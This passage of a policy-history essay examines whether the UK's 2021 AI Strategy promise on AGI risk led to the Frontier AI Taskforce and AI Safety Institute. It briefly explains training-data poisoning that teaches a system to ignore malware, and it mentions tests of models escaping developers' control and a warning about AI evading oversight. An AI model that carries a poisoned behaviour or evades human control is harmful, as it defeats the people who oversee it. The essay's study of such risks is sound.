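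Officials had by then overhauled the confidential assessment too. They had taken advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering and several hundred other contributors, and for some risks they now looked five years ahead. The Lords committee had asked for a separate 15-year view of slow-moving and low-likelihood risks, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted 15 to 25 years. When Clement-Jones pressed Neville-Rolfe on this, she agreed that the main focus was on the next five years and offered to discuss it with him later. The five-year horizon was an improvement, but anyone in 2022 who expected AGI in ten years would still have left it out of the assessment.

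Neville-Rolfe named AI as a danger only once, when she called it a "chronic" risk, like climate change. She meant a risk that puts continuous pressure on communities, the economy and security, and so needs a different response from sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. The category suits some effects of AI, such as lost jobs or a gradual decline in trust in what people read online, but it fits non-aligned AGI poorly, because a system that escaped human control might do most of its harm quickly. Still, the chronic category was the only part of the official scheme meant for dangers beyond the next few years, so an official who wanted the government to think about AGI would have had to put it there.

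The government was slow to publish anything on chronic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that the 2023 National Risk Register left them out. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science later produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* as a companion to the Register. It came out in June 2025, almost four years after the Strategy, and by then the Taskforce had become a permanent institute.

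### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ is the agency most likely to have taken part in action 10. It employs more technical specialists than the other intelligence agencies and includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects the country's computer systems. In the Strategy's passage on AGI, the government cited GCHQ's February 2021 paper on AI ethics, which was about the agency's own use of AI.

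The only new item on GCHQ in the Action Plan continued that line of work. The agency was writing internal policy for "ethical and legally compliant AI", and working with partners so that different bodies' AI policies would be "highly aligned", meaning consistent with each other. Such rules are important because a spy agency with powerful software could do great harm to people's privacy, but they would not help anyone anticipate or prevent a catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI.

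The National Cyber Security Centre worked on protecting AI systems from people who want to corrupt or deceive them. It led the writing of a report on "data supply chain security" for a European standards body. The data supply chain is the route by which training data reaches an AI system's developers. Someone who tampers with the data along the way can teach the system to misbehave, for example to ignore one kind of malicious software. The UK Government mentioned the report in the Strategy as already published. In August 2022 the Centre published principles for the security of machine learning, which covered similar attacks.

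An AI system trained on poisoned data would do things its owners never intended, so this work comes closer to non-aligned AI than GCHQ's ethical rules do. Some of its methods, such as checking how a system behaves on unfamiliar inputs, would be useful for both security and alignment. But in the Centre's work the danger always starts with an attacker. The 2021 commitment also covered systems that go wrong without being attacked, and even a perfectly secure system can pursue the wrong goal. The Centre's report on data also came out before the Strategy, so it cannot have been a response to it.

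The agencies did have a place to meet outside researchers, the National Security Technology Innovation exchange described in the Strategy. Officials, companies and academics worked together there on data science and AI to build better tools for the security services. They could also have discussed catastrophic risk there, but the public would not have heard about it.

The third partner in action 10, the Ministry of Defence, published one sentence on existential risk and no programme. The security side of government published a fair amount on AI during these sixteen months, which shows that the people who would have done the work existed but were busy with other aspects of AI.

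### Leading researchers

Researchers who study extreme risks gave the government plenty of advice in this period, but there is no evidence that the government sought them out for joint work.

Before the Strategy came out, Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge, had given evidence to the Lords committee at a session on technology (transcript published by the House of Lords). On 27 September 2021, five days after the Strategy's publication, eight researchers sent the Cabinet Office *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* on behalf of CSER (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021). The paper answered a public call for evidence on the resilience strategy that had been open since July, so the researchers would have had little time to take account of the new promise.

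CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing published after the Lords report, did not mention any joint work, though it would have been a natural place to do so. It listed the government's 2021 statement on AGI as significant progress, because the government had said for the first time that it took the risk seriously. It then looked forward to a risk management process that would give extreme risks "the attention they deserve".

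The other opportunities to contribute were similar. DCMS invited comments on its regulation paper until September 2022, and the Future of Compute panel took evidence from anyone with an interest. In the autumn, the House of Commons science committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI. It accepted evidence until 25 November 2022, according to the ICO's page on its own response, *UK Parliament consultation* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, so most witnesses wrote their evidence before AI governance became front-page news. Parliament rather than ministers ran the inquiry, so evidence from a university would not count as work with the government.

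A defender of the government could count all these consultations as working with leading researchers only by reading the commitment very loosely. In a consultation, the government invites anyone to respond, researchers write at their own expense, and officials may do nothing with the responses. Action 10 described researchers, defence and the security agencies working out together how to anticipate catastrophes. That would normally require at least a dedicated meeting, and more likely a commissioned study or an advisory group.

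The government could set up such arrangements when it chose to, and academics and officials planned, finished and published joint work on AI within the period. The government had the Alan Turing Institute examine how well regulators could deal with AI, and it paid for the Institute's review of research infrastructure. In its July 2022 press release on the two AI papers, it also announced that the Institute was publishing a report that day.

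The AI Council could also have been a route for this work. Its members came from universities as well as companies, and the government had promised to strengthen its role in carrying out the Strategy. It met every quarter, so it should have met about five times between the Strategy and the end of 2022. One discussion of catastrophic risk with someone from GCHQ present would have been an easy way to start on action 10. In the Action Plan, however, the government mentioned the Council only as a partner for future work.

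In August 2023 researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Turing Institute's centre for technology and security published a briefing paper to help the government understand and respond to AI risks. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged Britain "inadequately resilient" to those risks. Under Action 10, the government had promised to understand much the same problem. If officials had done so in 2022, they would have had less need for outsiders' help the following year. The researchers may not have known about classified work, and they had a reason to stress the gaps because they wanted ministers to act. But as specialists in security policy, they were more likely than most outsiders to have heard of any such work.

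### What silence proves about spies and about academics

There is no public trace of the promised work with either security agencies or researchers. How strongly this suggests that the work didn't happen depends on how likely it was to leave a public record, which differs between the two.

The lack of a public record is much weaker evidence against work by the security agencies than against work by academics, because agency work would probably be classified and academics have many more reasons to publicise theirs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that each group did the promised work. If agency work would stay out of the public record nine times out of ten, finding no record should lower the estimate for the agencies only to about 47 per cent. If academic work would stay hidden two times out of ten, the estimate for academics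 should fall to about 17 per cent. Any realistic figures will show a similar gap.

A sustained programme with several leading researchers would have been very hard to miss. Academics build careers on publications and list advisory roles on their web pages, universities report research income, and government departments have to publish details of all but their smallest contracts. In 2022, CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were urging the government to do more, so they would have had a reason to cite a joint project as a precedent. A private meeting or a study by researchers with security clearance might still have escaped notice.

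An assessment by the Office for AI would also have been hard to miss, because the Office regularly published studies and its ministers answered questions from Parliament.

Some civilian work on AI could have gone unreported out of habit. The Lords committee complained that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily" about national risks, and thought it did so partly because it feared criticism. But governments also like to take credit later. When the Cabinet Office replied to the Lords in 2022, it said officials had already identified many of the committee's proposals themselves. Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary who sat on the committee, told the House that ministers and officials had given no such impression when giving evidence.

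After ChatGPT's release, ministers had even more reason to say that they had foreseen the danger and had been working on it since 2021. They could have said so in general terms without revealing the agencies' methods. No minister appears to have made that claim about actions 9 or 10, and Scully did not make it when he had the chance in February 2023. This makes substantial secret work somewhat less likely but does not rule it out.

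Agency heads can also warn about AI escaping human control without revealing secrets. The House of Lords Library quotes the director general of MI5 warning of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said this years after the Strategy, when such concerns were common in government, so it is little evidence of what his staff were doing in 2022. Neither GCHQ nor the National Cyber Security Centre appears to have published a similar warning in the sixteen months after the Strategy.

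## Where the Frontier AI Taskforce came from

By autumn 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce was doing much of what the government had promised two years earlier. It was building tests for dangerous abilities in the most capable AI systems, and its advisory board included the director of GCHQ and leading AI researchers. This overlap is the best reason to think the 2021 commitment led to the Taskforce. Its early history is a reason to doubt it, because ministers first announced the Taskforce as a way to give Britain its own capability in the technology behind ChatGPT, and safety became its main job about three months later.

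| Date | What happened | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The AI Council urged ministers to act on large language models | National capability |
| March 2023 | The government announced a taskforce on foundation models | "UK sovereign capability" |
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers gave it £100 million | National capability, adoption in public services, and safe and reliable models |
| 12 June 2023 | Rishi Sunak announced that three AI companies would give the government access to their models | Research and safety |
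| 18 June 2023 | Ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair | Safety research before an international summit |
| 7 September 2023 | It became the Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluating risk from the most capable AI |
| 2 November 2023 | It became the AI Safety Institute | Testing new types of AI |

### A taskforce for national capability

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December the AI Council, the government's expert advisers, drafted a memo titled *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). It called for "national and sovereign capability" and warned that Britain otherwise risked "handing the keys" to the technology to overseas companies. According to a University of Cambridge web page, *AI Council*, the Council wrote to the science minister that month to ask for an action plan. Here the Council was worried about dependence on foreign firms, which a British company could have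 eased by building its own large model, whether or not that model was safe.

The first official mention of a taskforce came in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the 2021 statement on security and foreign policy. The UK government wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown the potential of foundation models, and that a "government-industry task force" would strengthen Britain's position in them. It put this in a chapter on gaining "strategic advantage" over other countries, separate from the chapter on vulnerabilities such as energy supply, disinformation and cyberattacks. The paragraph on the taskforce does not mention safety or AGI. According to Tech Monitor, analysts hoped the taskforce would lead to a British large language model.

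The UK government announced the funding on 24 April in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Ministers said they would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and they expected the first pilots within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and cited research suggesting that wide use of such systems could triple productivity growth.

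In April, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said that "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of AI systems. She reasoned that the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to use it. Safety in this sense includes preventing a chatbot from giving patients bad advice, which is worthwhile but very different from the concern that people might lose control of a future system.

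The AI Council welcomed the Taskforce in the same month. In *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the Council's members listed seven things national capability should achieve, including testing the limits of models, raising productivity and protecting national security. They also wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans". Ministers had expected the Council to hold them to the National AI Strategy, but its case for national capability did not include the future danger of AGI.

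### Seven weeks in spring

On 12 June, seven weeks after the funding announcement, Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about "the most extreme risks of all". He announced that the leading laboratories would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the speech.

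Six days later, the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said safety research would be a key focus in the coming months, ahead of the first global summit on AI safety. Hogarth said Sunak wanted to "supercharge the field of AI safety".

On 12 September, Hogarth said to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Sunak's government had told him to quickly build a research team that could help work out suitable "guardrails" for the technology (*Large language models*, 2023). When Baroness Harding asked how he would spend the £100 million, he said primarily on recruiting AI researchers. She also asked whether the Taskforce had given up on opportunities for Britain. He said it had not, and described this as "a sequencing challenge" in which national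 security risks came first because ignoring them could have serious consequences.

The change of name on 7 September made the new priority official. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, the government said it was "explicitly acknowledging" the Taskforce's role in evaluating risks from the most advanced AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce was still formally responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability.

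The Taskforce was founded for competitiveness, so it is weak evidence that the 2021 passage on AGI led to its creation. If someone who cared about that passage had designed it, safety would probably have been prominent in March. An official could have presented a safety project as an economic one to win over the Treasury by appealing to its interest in growth. But no participant appears to have described doing this, although by September those involved had good reason to boast of it.

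### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said the institute put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed as chair, and the advisory board also stayed. Some of the Taskforce's other functions remained in the science department, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The split completed the change begun in June, since safety was now the permanent body's whole purpose.

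The Institute's early work included testing whether new models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their developers' control. The last of these tests concerns a form of non-aligned AI. TIME reported that the Institute had tested 16 models by January 2025.

Labour, which took office in July 2024, said it would give the Institute a legal basis and "a permanent remit", according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* presented the change as a move towards the Trump administration's looser approach to AI. At a summit in Paris that week, US vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to Fortune (2025).

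The institute continued its work on dangerous models after the name change. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government money. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. The institute had no regulatory power and kept much of its research private. The prime minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance and announced in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is a separate body.

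### New models

The founding of the Taskforce in March and April 2023 and its turn to safety in June need separate explanations. The release of ChatGPT explains the founding very well. Ministers named ChatGPT in both announcements and acted within four months of its release, whereas they had left the 2021 commitment without a dedicated team for about eighteen months.

In November, Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave a fuller explanation to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said Sunak had seen the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm". GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models of 2024, and said nobody could predict what those models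 would be able to do.

Clifford added that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at about the time DCMS was asking regulators to leave hypothetical risks alone, and then tested it for six months. If officials had been monitoring AI progress "precisely and promptly", as the government had promised, they might have heard about the model from the company or from outside testers. Instead, ministers learned what such systems could do at roughly the same time as the public.

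New models do not explain why the British response turned to safety, since other governments saw the same chatbots and responded differently. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords committee that during the Taskforce's first months France had directed €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider innovation.

### Warnings and the meeting in Downing Street

The turn fits better with what scientists and company heads said that spring. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) presents the statement as background to Sunak's June announcement of the summit, and describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic".

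Sunak had already met three of the executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at Downing Street in late May. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that it began with economic opportunities, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by raising the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got them to agree to let his government test models before release.

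The dates do not quite fit, because the meeting took place about three weeks before the speech of 12 June, and so about a week before the statement came out. The three men may have already signed the statement and told Sunak about it, or the two witnesses may have merged the meeting with a later conversation. The order of events is too uncertain to treat the published statement as the cause of the meeting.

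Sunak remembered the meeting slightly differently in 2026, when he told The New York Times that his visitors had said AI's abilities were accelerating and that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". The newspaper traced the Institute's origin to this meeting. The Taskforce cannot have begun there, because it already existed and had its funding. The meeting is a good explanation for the safety testing, because it gave the government something to test.

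Both accounts say Sunak chose the new direction, and Hogarth's evidence agrees. Sunak had other influences too. New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but doesn't say whether this was before or after the funding announcement. Sunak's own recollections need some caution because he had applied in 2025 to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). That gave him a reason to remember the company heads as candid and himself as quick to respond. But TIME published its account before he applied, and based it on what other people said.

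### Advisers with investments

Clifford advised ministers on the Taskforce while they looked for a chair, and TIME reported in 2024 that he had "helped design" it. He ran a company that invests in people who want to start technology firms, chaired a government research agency, and knew the leaders of the main AI companies personally.

Investigative journalists thought such people had too much influence. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by The Citizens, pointed out that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company in 2017. Byline Times (2023) published the group's warning that private interests might unduly influence the Taskforce, and noted that some members belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose followers worry about extreme risks from AI. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after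 taking the job, which was unpaid, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*.

Through these connections, the companies' view of AI could reach Downing Street quickly. It is harder to say whether the connections distorted the Taskforce's purpose. One piece of evidence against capture is that the government asked the laboratories for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and an AI company's most valuable asset. A body set up to please the companies would hardly have started with that request. The companies' main leverage was their control of the models, and they refused. The government dropped the request once it found that it could run its tests through a chat interface. TIME reported that officials then judged it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them.

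Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. That is a reason to rely more on what he told MPs in 2023 than on anything he says about the period now, though it does not reveal his motives at the time.

### Earlier work by officials

Official work on extreme risks from AI began late, in April 2023. The UK Government wrote that the Government Office for Science researched its paper on frontier AI from that month until September. It thanked more than 50 experts for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". If the Office for AI had spent 2022 assessing long-term safety, the scientists would have had a draft to start from and the experts might have had more time.

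Nitarshan Rajkumar's contribution may have begun a little earlier. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, Clifford, in a comment to UKTN, credited him with much of the government's progress in AI "over the last 18 months". That suggests he started around February 2023, still after ChatGPT's release.

The Taskforce may also have earlier origins in Boris Johnson's Downing Street. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, a former member of the team recruited by Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, recalled frequent conversations with AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by systems they could not understand or control. The writer said these fears were why the Taskforce was holding a summit. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, so some of these conversations may predate the National AI Strategy. They may have influenced its passages on AGI, although nothing published confirms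 this.

British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* traces the Frontier AI Taskforce's form to the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce had a protected budget, fast approval from ministers and permission to take risks, none of which the 2021 commitment had.

### Who credited the 2021 commitment

None of the founding documents or founders' accounts examined here credits the 2021 commitment with leading to the Taskforce. Government press releases rarely include a history of policy, so the omission alone would mean little, but ministers did name the Taskforce's forerunners. In April they cited the Integrated Review Refresh, the Vaccine Taskforce and the White Paper. In June they cited the White Paper again and said that developing AI responsibly "underpins the government's AI strategy", which could refer to the 2021 document or to policy in general. The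 UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* traces the Institute to the Taskforce and the summit, but no further back.

Members of the AI Council described the National AI Strategy's provisions on skills, investment and regulation as part of a framework for thinking about foundation models. They called the White Paper a refresh of the Strategy's Pillar 3.

Participants described the Frontier AI Taskforce as a fresh start. Hogarth wrote in its first progress report that his team had begun "from a standing start". He told the Lords that private companies had until then been working out the national security implications of their own software, and that nobody had connected this work with the experts inside governments. He thought it was probably the first time that the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and two leading AI researchers had sat on one advisory board.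 Clifford told TIME in 2024 that, before 2023, governments had no established channels to OpenAI and Anthropic like those they had with one another.

Hogarth's evidence to Parliament, in which he described the two communities as unconnected, makes secret work by the agencies somewhat less likely than the public silence alone does. The director of GCHQ was on his board, and he was working with its specialists. If the agencies had spent 2022 working with outside researchers on catastrophic risks from AI, as promised in action 10, somebody would probably have told him before he gave evidence. However, he had an interest in making his own work look new, and the agencies might have had contacts he never heard about.

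*A New National Purpose*, a June 2023 Tony Blair Institute report by Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, called for the Office for AI to provide "a better foresight function" and proposed dissolving the AI Council. Blair and Hague evidently thought the Office was not looking ahead well enough, although long-term safety was part of its job.

### Without the passage on AGI

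The judgements below are about a hypothetical case in which the government published the National AI Strategy without its two passages on AGI and the accompanying actions, and every other event happened as it did. They are inferences from the timing and from what participants said.

| Part of the response in 2023 | Without the 2021 commitment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A taskforce on foundation models | Almost certainly the same | Ministers and the AI Council argued from ChatGPT and competition |
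| £100 million | Almost certainly the same | Ministers justified it by growth and public services |
| The turn to safety | Very probably the same | It followed the warnings and meetings of spring 2023 |
| Access to companies' models | Very probably the same | Sunak obtained it from the company heads directly |
| Security officials on the advisory board | Probably the same | Hogarth wanted them because of cyber and biological threats |
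| AGI in the White Paper | Possibly vaguer or absent | The Office for AI worked on both documents |

The commitment may still have helped in ways that leave little evidence, by making AGI a respectable subject in Whitehall. An official who raised it in 2022 could point to a paper that ministers had presented to Parliament and so look less eccentric. By June 2023 officials no longer needed that protection, because the heads of the AI companies were publicly warning about extinction. The commitment was therefore most useful between September 2021 and the spring of 2023, when the government did very little about AGI.

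The 2021 commitment could also have attracted researchers who preferred to work for a government that had taken the risk seriously in writing. This would matter most in Rajkumar's case, given how much Clifford and Hogarth say he achieved. His published farewell didn't mention the commitment as a reason for joining. If he ever says that it drew him in, the estimate of its influence should rise considerably, and the summit and the Institute might both have come more slowly or been different without it.

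Alternatively, the commitment and the Taskforce may share a cause. British universities, charities and companies had for years employed people who worried about advanced AI. Some of them urged the government to act in 2021, and others advised or joined it in 2023. If civil servants had deleted the commitment at the last minute, those people would still have been there when Sunak wanted help. Hogarth told TIME that "a community of researchers" had been waiting for this kind of public service. However, his first partners were mostly American groups such as ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, and did not include the British centres that had welcomed the 2021 commitment.

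The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain, with about a tenth of the money, and The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed similar bodies. Britain would therefore very likely have such an institute by now even without the 2021 commitment, though the comparison is rough, partly because Britain's example influenced some of the other countries. Sunak's personal interest, DeepMind's presence in London and the recent memory of the Vaccine Taskforce are each better supported than the commitment as explanations for why Britain moved early and spent more.

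Keeping the promises would have made more difference than deleting them, because by June 2023 the government could have had people who knew the laboratories and how to test a model. Instead, the companies agreed to "early or priority access" before anyone in Downing Street knew what it meant in practice. A small team spent the following weeks trying to find out, and officials privately conceded that asking for the model weights had been a mistake.
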